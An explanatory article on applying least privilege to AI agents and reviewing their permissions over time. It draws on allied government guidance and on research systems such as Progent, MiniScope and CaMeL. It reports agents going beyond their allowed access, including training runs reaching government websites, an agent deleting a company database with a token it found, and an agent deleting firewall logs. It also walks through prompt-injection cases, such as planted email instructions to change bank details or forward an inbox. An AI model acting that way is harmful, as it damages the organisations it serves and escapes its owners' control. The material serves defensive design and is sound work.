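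Approval would have been easier to get in the gym case, where one person was giving instructions and could have answered a question. ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with other users or outside services. But the request for approval would have to describe the action accurately. Andrew would probably have refused to remove a named member from the list, but might have agreed to let the assistant "test the waiting list".

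OpenAI could hardly have asked a person to approve every web request across billions of runs. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that the company has chosen monitoring and network restrictions instead. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that the alarm allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. The New South Wales hack also shows that faster detection doesn't necessarily prevent a breach.

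The gym and Medicare incidents depended most on the other party's system. The agents' attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare offer a comparison because they were part of the same research activity. The agents got only material that appears to have been public where access controls held, but an agent obtained internal files where they failed. ASD has since warned organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale".

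Because an organisation that deploys an agent can't repair every website the agent might visit, it can reduce the risk only by limiting where the agent goes and what kinds of requests it sends. Website owners can't choose which agents visit, but they can check every request, including requests from users who have already logged in.

A later review of permissions would have helped in the fewest cases. A company that still used Drift every day would probably have kept the connection to Salesforce, although a careful reviewer might have narrowed its access. At PocketOS, a review could have prevented the deletion, but only if the staff had checked everything the token could do, because they thought they already knew what it was for.

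## How is least privilege applied to an agent?

To apply least privilege to an agent, an organisation gives it its own identity, lists the few things it may do, and has software outside the model check every request against that list. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends all of these measures, though they are spread across its advice on designing, developing and operating agents. The measures depend on one another, so the order in which they are built matters. For example, a service can't check what an agent may do until it can identify the agent making the request.

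### Identity, registry and approved tools

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Typically, the agent's program holds a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to that agent. The program signs its messages with the private key, and the service receiving them checks the signatures with the public key. Because the private key never travels over the network, someone listening to the connection can't copy it.

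The agencies also recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are, and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, so that an attacker can't reuse a recorded message. Agents should also prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. None of these checks detects prompt injection, because an agent that follows injected instructions still has a valid key and unmodified code.

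When a request arrives, the service looks up the key in the trusted registry to find the agent's role, such as "invoice checker".

The agencies also want organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. The version matters because an update can add functions. For example, an update might let a read-only calendar tool delete entries, and every agent connected to it would gain that ability. Listing the bad tools instead would be impractical because there are so many tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

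### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

An agent with a defined role and a list of approved tools can still have more access than it needs. An approved email tool, for example, might let it read one mailbox or a thousand. The agencies therefore advise organisations to limit permissions "to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". An organisation following this advice would replace "access to email" with "read messages in the orders mailbox until 31 March".

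For high-impact or privileged actions, the agencies want just-in-time credentials, which the agent receives only when it needs them. The agent's program requests a credential from an issuing service, which checks the request and returns one that works for that action and expires soon afterwards. An attacker who searched the agent's files before the request would not find the credential there. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent found a file containing a token that could delete the company's database.

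Short-lived credentials do little against an agent that is already misbehaving, since it can request a new one at any time. Protection then depends on how the issuing service checks those requests.

### Why must the check happen at every request?

The agencies recommend that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request. It compares the details of the request with written rules, then allows or refuses it. A separate policy enforcement point between the agent and the tool carries out the decision. This design comes from zero trust, and the agencies tell organisations to align their controls with NIST's guidance on zero trust architecture.

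The agencies' support-ticket agent relied on saved decisions instead. Suppose the system approved the new scheduling component at 9 a.m. and an attacker took it over at 11 a.m. If the attacker then asked to change a customer's account, the system would have allowed it based on the 9 a.m. approval.

Frequent checks need narrow permissions to work well. If the rules let the scheduling component change any account at any time, the policy decision point would still have wrongly approved the request when it checked again at eleven. A better rule might allow changes only to the account of a customer with an open ticket, and only to the details mentioned in the ticket.

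Checking only the agent's permissions can also be a mistake. The patching agent, for example, deleted firewall logs when an insider outside the privileged IT group asked it to. Narrower file access would have prevented this, but access can't always be narrowed enough. If the agent's job included archiving old logs for the IT group, it would need some power over logs, and only the requester's identity would distinguish a proper request from an improper one.

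*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* puts the general point well. If a user delegates to an agent and the agent calls a tool, it isn't enough to ask whether the agent holds a credential. The system must ask whether the right person authorised that specific action. A simple rule would allow only actions in the intersection of two sets:

allowed actions = (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the requester may do)

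Under this rule, the insider couldn't have used the agent to delete logs, or to install the patch unless he was allowed to install patches himself. That may be too strict, because organisations often set up a service so that people can get something done without having the permission to do it themselves. An employee who can't edit the payroll database may still ask payroll to correct her address. A more practical policy would specify what each group may *request* from the agent. Any employee might request a patch, while only the IT group could request changes to logs.

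### Separate roles and limited delegation

The agencies recommend dividing work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The orchestrator plans the work, the reader gathers information and the actuator carries out actions. If an attacker plants instructions in a supplier's email, the reader encounters them first, and it has no permission to make payments. But the reader has to report what it found, so the attack can still succeed if the report repeats the instructions and the orchestrator follows them. The agencies therefore also want strict controls on what passes from one agent to another.

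When an agent delegates part of its authority, the grant can be set to expire after the time the job needs. For instance, a sub-agent that reads three supply contracts might get access to those files for 30 minutes, with the grant recorded in the chain.

The sub-agent should also never receive more authority than the agent that created it. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to delete files could create one that is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that in a well-formed system, authority can only shrink as it passes down the chain.

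### An agent with 12 permissions

Suppose a company uses an agent to restock office supplies in Perth. Unlike the agencies' procurement agent, this one has exactly 12 permissions:

| No. | Resource | Operation | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock records | Read | Office supplies in Perth | 31 March |
| 2 | Purchase requests | Read | Office supplies in Perth | 31 March |
| 3 | Supplier records | Read | Names and order addresses of four approved suppliers | 31 March |
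| 4 | Supplier catalogues | Search | The four approved suppliers | 31 March |
| 5 | Orders mailbox | Read | Messages from the four suppliers | 31 March |
| 6 | Orders mailbox | Send | To the four suppliers' order addresses | 31 March |
| 7 | Purchase orders | Draft | Up to $2,000 per order | 31 March |
| 8 | Purchase orders | Submit | One order of up to $500 to an approved supplier | 10 minutes after issue |
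| 9 | Purchase orders | Cancel | One of the agent's own orders, before dispatch | 10 minutes after issue |
| 10 | Delivery records | Read | The agent's own orders | 31 March |
| 11 | Invoices | Read | The agent's own orders | 31 March |
| 12 | Invoices | Mark as ready to pay | One invoice that matches its order and delivery | 10 minutes after issue |

The three permissions that let the agent commit the company to something use just-in-time credentials. The agent can draft an order for $2,000, but a person has to submit anything over $500. The other nine permissions expire on 31 March unless someone renews them. The expiry date matters even if the system checks every request, because *CreepScope* (2026) points out that authorising each call correctly is different from maintaining least privilege over an agent's lifetime.

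Suppose Priya, an office manager, asks for more printer paper. The model produces a request to place a $340 order with one of the four suppliers. The agent's program signs the request and sends it to the policy decision point, which finds the agent's key in the registry and the purchasing tool on the approved list. Permission 8 covers the order because the supplier is approved and the price is under $500. The rules also let Priya request supplies for Perth. The agent receives a credential for this one order, and the purchasing system accepts the credential and places the order.

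The next day, an attacker who has broken into a supplier's email account sends the orders mailbox a message with hidden instructions to replace the supplier's bank details with the attacker's. Permission 5 allows the agent to read the message, and let's assume the model is completely deceived and requests an edit to the supplier's record. The policy decision point finds only one permission for supplier records, number 3, which allows reading. It refuses the request and logs it, and this works even if nothing in the process recognises the message as an attack.

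The attacker could do better by asking for things the agent is allowed to do. Twenty orders of $480 would cost the company $9,600, and each would pass the check on its own. The company could add a monthly limit to permission 8, but the policy decision point would then have to keep a running total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, identifies limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in this field. The other is enforcement while the agent is running.

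### Do common agent frameworks check each request?

Many agents lack these controls by default. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) says that agents normally act as a single principal with full access to all their tools and data. They can call any tool at any time, even while an attacker controls them.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools to give an agent, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call, with its actual recipient or amount, is authorised before carrying it out. In the restocking example, this would be like giving the agent the purchasing tool without the $500 limit. The paper proposes ScopeGate, which checks each call against fixed rules and blocks any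 it can't authorise.

Developers can't safely leave the choice of tool to the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study that gave 11 agents a choice between tools in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Progent: rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that places a rule checker between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. For example, a rule might let the agent send a Slack message only to Alice. The system checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. The checker is ordinary software, so an attacker can't use persuasive wording to get an exception.

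A language model writes Progent's rules, because nobody could write a new set by hand for every task. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack. The model then proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. After the lookup, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

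The attacker could also try to trick the model that writes the rules. To prevent this, Progent compares the old and new policies before applying a change. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions like this one, makes the comparison. The model can therefore propose any policy it likes, but it can't increase the agent's permissions without approval.

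Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Attackers had planted instructions in the data the agent read. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies.

| Setting on AgentDojo | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
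| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

On ASB, another benchmark with ten agent scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks.

The 1.0% does not measure the benefit of the expansion check, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion in that test to simulate a careless user. The improvement came from the rules that the model wrote. The researchers also tried three attacks designed to trick the policy-writing model, again approving every expansion, and these raised the success rate only slightly. The 0% depends on a reviewer who would reject a malicious recipient and never grant unrestricted use of a tool that sends money,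 and a tired employee might be less careful.

The benchmark was also easier than real use in some ways. The researchers removed two attacks that persuaded the agent to book a different legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. That is a fair reason, but real attackers will try such attacks. Newer models also resist more attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

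*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, so that it does not stop attacks on the agent's written answers. It adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results might cause an update to loosen the rules. The last criticism may refer to a version of Progent without the expansion check. With the check, such an update would still need approval, so the criticism applies mainly when users approve everything.

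Progent's approval rule would be unworkable if it constantly interrupted people. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, the kind that need approval. The proportion could be higher in an office, where tasks may be less predictable than in a benchmark.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits an agent's permissions without having a model choose them. The system uses OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already define. The agent submits a list of the calls it plans to make, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers them. It then prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have. The user can refuse a scope or allow it once, for the session or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent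 and attaches them only to calls that pass its check.

Finding the smallest set is hard because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that can authorise them. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of operations it allows, then looks for the combination with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan. Suppose a plan needs to read an event and list the user's calendars. Scope A allows reading events and two other operations, for a weight of 3. Scope B allows listing calendars and two others, also for a weight of 3. Scope C allows both calls and two others, for a weight of 4. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give A and B, with a total weight of 6, but C alone covers the plan with a weight of 4.

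Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and asked language models, instead of MiniScope, to choose the scopes. The best proprietary models chose the same scopes as MiniScope 70–83% of the time, and open-source models did so 20–34% of the time. The proprietary models usually chose enough access for the task, but often more than it needed. When requests involved several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scopes allowed 1.47 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and GPT-5's allowed 1.12 times as many.

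Researchers also used MiniScope to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete emails, although ChatGPT's interface described the connector as read-only. The companies may have fixed these connectors since, but the finding shows that well-resourced developers also grant too much access.

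MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a request took. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Confirming half of all requests would annoy most people, but a simulated security-conscious user confirmed only about a quarter as often as they would have if each type of operation needed separate approval.

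The researchers evaluated the permissions, delays and confirmations, but they didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. In one of their examples, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent's new plan requires full access to Gmail, so MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse. If the user had already granted full access, MiniScope would allow the deletion.

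*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. Suppose two scopes each allow the call that a task needs and three others. One would let the agent delete events, and the other would let it read colleagues' calendars. Both have a cost of 4, and neither contains the other, so there is no single "least" privilege. Zhu and colleagues let developers change how MiniScope calculates costs, but the developers still have to decide which harm is worse.

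### CaMeL and CapScope: limits set before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, another system from 2025, handles injection differently. According to Shi and colleagues, it plans the order of steps and the flow of data from the user's trusted request, so text the agent reads later can't change the plan. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels each piece of data by its origin and checks those labels before every tool call. A policy could then allow the agent to email a document to an address the user typed, but not to one that came from a stranger's message.

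An ordinary list of permissions can't make that distinction, because both calls use the same tool and the same operation. But the approach has drawbacks. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires developers to change the agent's internal design and affects how well agents complete tasks. They were promoting a rival system, but the second point is plausible, since a plan made in advance is hard to adapt to what the agent discovers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do, and recommends replacing it with a simpler language designed for security.

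*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which applies a similar idea to coding agents. It turns a prediction of what a task will require into a ceiling on the agent's authority. It does this before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, so instructions hidden there can't influence the ceiling. When the agent creates a sub-agent, it proposes how much authority to give it, and that authority must stay within the ceiling. This is close to the agencies' advice on delegation, with software enforcing the limit.

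### Can anyone scope an open-ended task in advance?

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as representing "all possible programs at once", because it can carry out so many different functions. If someone asks an agent to "sort out the Perth office", no list of permissions written beforehand will cover everything the agent needs and nothing more. NIST has not yet settled how to deal with this in its work on agent identity.

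An organisation can avoid much of the problem by giving agents narrower tasks. The model inside the restocking agent could do many other things, but the company only needs to decide what restocking requires. The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, which fits their advice to begin with clearly defined tasks. The company would lose some of the convenience of a general assistant and would have to register more agents and control more handovers between them, but this is probably worthwhile for routine business tasks.

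Some narrow tasks are still unpredictable. Staged grants can help, because the agent starts with few permissions and asks for more as needed. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes, the Model Context Protocol recommends this approach, and MiniScope and Progent both use versions of it. Its weakness is that a legitimate need and an attacker's instruction can arrive in the same email. When the agent asks to read more messages because Alice's list requires it, the request looks much like one prompted by an attacker. A fixed ceiling like CapScope's avoids this problem but will stop some legitimate tasks partway. Progent's tests show the same trade-off, since the agent completed fewer tasks when the researchers switched off policy updates.

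The remaining option is to write a new policy for each task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* suggests that administrators could write these policies or that software could infer them from the user's prompt. Administrators can set firm limits for a whole company but can't write rules for thousands of requests a day. A model can, but it may make the policy too broad, as the models in Zhu and colleagues' tests often did, or leave out a permission the task needs. An attacker may also influence the policy if the model reads untrusted text before writing it.

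Combining the two seems safer. Progent lets an organisation set general rules that a task's policy can't override. The restocking company could forbid any change to bank details and let a model decide which catalogue the agent may search for each task. If the model made a mistake, the agent might search the wrong catalogue, but it couldn't redirect a payment.

All of these methods work best when an agent uses tools with clear names and inputs. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking is much harder to restrict. A rule can limit "submit order", but a click at a certain point on the screen could submit an order, delete a file or close a window. Shi and colleagues suggest that future policies could restrict clicks to certain regions of the screen. Until that works reliably, the restrictions will have to come from the agent's account, so a company that wants a screen-based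 agent to restock supplies should give it an account that can't do much else.

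## What is re-permissioning, and how is it carried out?

Re-permissioning means repeatedly reviewing an agent's existing permissions and renewing, narrowing or revoking each one, to counter the permission accumulation described earlier. The word seems to come, in this sense, from CSO Online's *Stopping the quiet drift toward excessive agency with re-permissioning* (2026), an opinion article by an outside contributor. The article appeared on 30 April, a day before New Zealand published the joint guidance. The six agencies recommend many of the same measures without using the word.

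The contributor says the aim is to control agents' autonomy appropriately, not to limit it. Companies would run a "continuous permission audit" to find agents that are slowly gaining power. They would also check permissions against policy, look for irregular behaviour and test their agents with prompt injections. A person would have to be involved when an agent handles sensitive data, financial decisions, changes to access or major operational updates. The contributor advises against giving agents tools "just in case" and wants companies to vet the outside software that agents rely on.

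The contributor sets out aims more than a procedure, and doesn't explain who should carry out the audit, how often, or how an auditor would recognise an unnecessary permission. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky calls the same problem "authority drift". He argues that it goes unnoticed because processes evaluate only each new piece of access, not everything an agent can reach.

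### What the agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to compare their registry of agents periodically with the agents that are running. If a running agent isn't in the registry, an employee may have set it up without approval. A registered agent that no longer runs may still have working keys, and nobody is likely to notice if a thief uses them.

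The agencies also want operators to log changes to agents' identities and privileges, and to audit them regularly for "drift, impersonation or misconfiguration". An auditor might see that an agent has gained access to three folders since the last audit, and ask who approved the change.

An audit of changes can miss access that was too broad from the start. An auditor reviewing the agencies' hypothetical procurement agent might have found no change to question. To notice the excess, someone would have had to compare the agent's access with its purpose.

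The agencies also recommend "trigger-action protocols" that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, without waiting for an audit. If an agent that normally reads ten supplier records a day requests 5,000, software could suspend its access within seconds. A false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, so someone has to be available to restore access.

The agencies suggest rolling back an agent's autonomy and access after a failure. A company that lets an agent place small orders by itself might go back to approving each order after the agent buys from the wrong supplier.

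The agencies set no interval for any of these reviews. They write "periodically" and "regularly", which lets each organisation choose an interval to suit its risks. But a company that reviewed its agents every three years could also claim to be following the guidance.

### The steps of a review

The agencies' advice and the published practice of vendors and researchers can be combined into six steps:

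1. List every agent and the person responsible for it.
2. List everything each agent can reach.
3. Compare this access with the agent's logged use and its approved purpose.
4. Renew, narrow or revoke each permission, or make it available only on demand.
5. Test the result.
6. Record each decision and who made it.

The list of agents should contain enough detail to show what the company originally approved. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table for security teams with one row per workflow. Each row shows how much autonomy the agent has, who is accountable for it and when the grant expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends also recording the agent's model, memory stores and data sources, and whether it can create sub-agents. A reviewer could then notice that a company has replaced the model, even if the agent's permissions haven't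 changed.

An agent's account settings don't fully show what it can reach. Michael Scott, security chief at the software company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that he first checks which identity an agent operates under. If the agent uses the credentials of whoever is running it, its access varies by user, and the reviewer has to consider every user's access.

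A single credential can also grant far more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise open issues in one GitHub repository. If the user logs in with a common type of broad access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. A reviewer who saw only that the assistant was "connected to GitHub" would miss nearly all of this. The reviewer also has to look for credentials that tools store or that someone has left in a file, as at PocketOS.

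Next, the reviewer compares the agent's permissions with its logs. This works only if the logs are complete. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take. In the others, a permission that seems unused may have been used without being logged.

A reviewer can't tell from the logs alone whether the agent *should* have used a permission. The reviewer also needs a written purpose that is specific enough to exclude some uses. "Restock office supplies in Perth" would work, but "support the purchasing team" could justify almost any use.

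The reviewer can then decide what to do with each permission. They might narrow it, for example by replacing access to every mailbox with access to one. If the agent needs the permission only occasionally, they might grant it on demand, so that the agent has it for a single job and then loses it.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes adding and removing an agent's permanent permissions based on what it uses. If the agent has needed the same temporary permission in a set share of its recent tasks, such as 15 of the last 20, software suggests making it permanent. If the agent hasn't used a permanent permission during the review period, the software suggests removing it. The agent's owner decides in either case, because frequent use doesn't show that a permission is safe to hold all the time. The paper also warns that additions that each seem reasonable can add up to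 too much access. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

After a reviewer removes some of an agent's access, testing should confirm that the agent can still do its job and that the service refuses requests that use a revoked permission. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* points out that an agent's token or key may still be valid hours after someone revokes the underlying permission, so the service may not refuse these requests immediately. Revocation also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If confidential information is still in the agent's memory, an administrator has to delete it separately.

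Finally, someone else should be able to reconstruct the decision from the record. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes keeping a versioned document of an agent's authority, so that reviewers can compare the current version with the previous one. After an incident, investigators could use it to check whether the agent was supposed to have the access that caused the harm.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that using separate agents to take an action and to review it gives weaker protection than using separate people. Two agents built on the same model might make the same mistake or be misled by the same injected text. An AI system could still list the permissions for the review and flag unusual ones, with a person making the decisions.

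### How AWS combines software and human review

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, has published detailed instructions for reviewing agents. The instructions rely on AWS's own products, so they are partly an advertisement, but a company could follow the same approach with other tools.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends reviews by both software and people. Software can scan every agent's permissions daily and compare them with records of use. People can judge whether an agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work, whether they expected a recent change, and whether the agent's job still justifies its access. AWS argues that nobody acts on the findings if only software does the reviews, and that reviews are too infrequent if only people do them.

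Under AWS's instructions, staff use a tool called IAM Access Analyzer to look for unused or overly broad access, and they deal with its findings each week, starting with the most severe. Other software alerts the security team almost immediately when someone changes an agent's permissions. Formal reviews also take place at intervals that depend on the agent's risk, and someone signs off on the results.

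AWS doesn't specify these intervals either, but it criticises companies that review permissions only once a year or after an incident. It also advises against using the same schedule for every agent. An agent that can change live customer data should get more frequent reviews than one that answers questions about the staff handbook.

### When should a review take place?

Regular reviews limit how long an agent keeps a permission it no longer needs. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random point between reviews, the agent will keep it for half the time between reviews on average, and for the full time at most. The average is 45 days with a review every 90 days, and about six months with an annual review.

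Even reviews on the 90-day schedule can miss an entire attack. The known Salesforce thefts through Drift lasted about ten days, so there was roughly a one in nine chance that such a review would have fallen within that period. Reviews are more useful for removing access before an attack than for detecting one.

Some events should therefore prompt an immediate review. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a company should reapprove or narrow an agent's permissions when someone adds a tool, when a tool's description changes, or when the agent delegates work to a sub-agent. An outside company that runs a tool can change it without the agent's owner changing any code. *AgentRiskBOM* describes other changes that ordinary software checks may miss, such as weaker approval requirements or a new persistent memory.

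A new model is another good reason for a review, because it may use existing permissions in ways the old model didn't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats a change of model or prompt as a possible reason to revoke access, along with leaked credentials and signs of prompt injection.

A new type of data can also change the risk without changing the permissions. An agent that reads an office mailbox might be harmless until employees start sending medical certificates there. A new owner should review the agent as well, because she is now responsible for access she didn't approve.

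Scheduled reviews are still useful because an agent's need for access can end without any obvious event. For example, a team may gradually stop using a report while the agent that writes it keeps its access to the sales database. Nobody adds a tool or changes a setting, so nothing triggers a review.

### A review after six months

Suppose the Perth company launched its restocking agent in early October with the 12 permissions in the earlier table. In December, the accounts department took over matching invoices to deliveries. The head of purchasing, who owns the agent, reviews it in late March. By then, employees have given it eight more permissions, so it has 20.

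| No. | Permission | Used in the past 90 days? | Does the agent's purpose require it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | The original permissions for stock, requests, suppliers, email and orders | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| 10–12 | Read delivery records, read invoices, mark an invoice as ready to pay | No | No | Revoke |
| 13 | Export the year's orders for the accountants | No | Yes, after 30 June | Make on-demand |
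| 14 | Edit supplier records | Yes | No | Revoke |
| 15 | Read staff calendars | Yes | No | Revoke |
| 16 | Read Melbourne's stock records | No | No | Revoke |
| 17 | Draft orders for Melbourne | No | No | Revoke |
| 18 | Create video meetings | No | No | Revoke |
| 19 | Read the contracts folder | No | No | Revoke |
| 20 | Delete purchase requests | No | No | Revoke |

The agent used 11 of its 20 permissions, including two outside its purpose. Of the nine it didn't use, it will need one at the end of the financial year. The head of purchasing keeps the nine permissions the agent used for its purpose, makes the year-end one available on demand and revokes the other ten.

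A simpler rule would keep every permission the agent used and revoke the rest. Some security products already look for unused access. Palo Alto Networks' *Excessive user permissions to a project*, for example, describes a rule that flags users who haven't used their write access to a project for more than 90 days. The company says only that these users "may not" need the access, so asking them is safer than revoking it automatically.

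In Perth, the simpler rule would make the right decision on 17 of the 20 permissions, but its three mistakes would be serious. For example, it would revoke permission 13, so the agent would fail to produce the accountants' report in July. Checking a longer period wouldn't help, because the agent has not yet been through the end of a financial year.

The rule would also keep permissions 14 and 15 because the agent used them. An employee had added permission 14 so that the agent could correct a supplier's phone number. With that permission, the earlier email attack on a supplier's bank details could succeed. Permission 15, which lets the agent read calendars, is less dangerous, but the agent doesn't need access to employees' medical appointments to order paper.

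The contracts folder was a risk even though the agent never opened it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* follows a rule that, within one session, an agent shouldn't combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. The restocking agent already read suppliers' emails and replied to them. Permission 19 also gave it access to sensitive data, so a malicious email could have led it to send out a confidential contract.

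After making the changes, an administrator places a small test order and confirms that it goes through. She then tries to edit a test supplier's record with the agent's old credential, which should fail. She also tests the on-demand export, so that she can find any fault in March, before the accountants need it. The head of purchasing records the reasons for each decision and renews the agent's standing permissions until 30 September.

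### How well have older reviews worked?

Companies have long reviewed the access of employees and ordinary software, a practice often called access recertification. Typically, a manager receives a list of each employee's permissions and approves or rejects them. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes reviews of both accounts and privileges. Like the joint guidance, it lets organisations choose how often to carry out reviews. It also instructs them to remove or reassign privileges where necessary.

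The weakness of these reviews is that a busy manager can approve the whole list without reading it. She may not recognise the names of the permissions, and rejecting one could stop a colleague from working. People behave similarly when agents ask for permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may have been correct, and answering a prompt during a task differs from reviewing a list afterwards. But people who approve nearly every prompt can easily stop reading them.

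Cloud Security Alliance's *The Treasury Access Incident* argues that manual reviews are "outdated before they even begin" and recommends continuous monitoring instead of quarterly or annual checks. In the incident it discusses, outsiders discovered the unauthorised access, not an internal review. The paper's criticism of relying only on periodic reviews is fair, but one incident can't show how often reviews succeed, because permissions removed in time aren't reported as incidents.

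Agents may be harder to review than employees. Scott told Help Net Security that employees tend to accumulate access gradually, such as when they change roles, and that security teams know how to spot this, though they aren't always good at fixing it. An agent may work for several employees with different permissions and pass part of a task to another agent it has created. Scott's company requires a review before anyone can publish an agent or connect it to a new service.

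There may also be too many permissions for people to review carefully. A company with 200 agents that have 20 permissions each would face 4,000 decisions per round. At one minute each, that would take about 67 hours, or 267 hours a year for quarterly reviews, and a minute is too short to investigate a permission like number 14. *AI Security Priorities* warns that people could spend significant time managing agents' permissions under existing systems. AWS's advice to review the riskiest agents most often would reduce the work, but someone would first have to identify those agents correctly.

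Android, Google's mobile operating system, deals with the same problem automatically. Since version 11, it has reset sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, for apps that a user hasn't opened for several months. If the user later opens the app, it has to request those permissions again.

An automatic reset doesn't require the user to review anything, but it depends on whether the user has opened the app, not on whether the app needs each permission. An app that someone opens every day can keep access to the camera even if it never takes a picture. The user can usually undo a wrong reset with just a tap. The same approach would be more disruptive for an agent that produces a report overnight, because there might be nobody there to restore its access.

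### Has anyone tested reviews on AI agents?

No published study appears to have tested whether periodic reviews make AI agents safer. Such a study might follow two similar groups of agents for a year, review the permissions of only one group, and compare how much excess access each group has and how many of its tasks fail. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found only a few recent works that deal directly with agents' permissions. The research it covers includes ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to let them expire or to revoke them when circumstances change.

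*CreepScope* tests how much unnecessary access an agent has if its permissions expire after use. Its measure adds one point for each unnecessary permission at each step of a task. Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message, with a separate permission for each. If it holds all three throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at each step, for a score of 6. If it receives each permission when needed and then keeps it, the score is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the score is 0.

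The researchers applied this measure to 12 simulated workflows, with these average results:

| How the agent gets its permissions | Total score | Part of the score from permissions kept after their last use | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has every permission in the workflow's domain throughout | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Receives everything the task needs at the start and keeps it | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
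| Receives each permission when needed and keeps it | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Receives each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The design guaranteed the zeros, because the software knew in advance exactly what each step required. The identical scores of 13 are more informative, because they show that only removing permissions reduced the amount of access the agent kept but no longer needed. Giving it fewer permissions at the start, or giving them later, made no difference.

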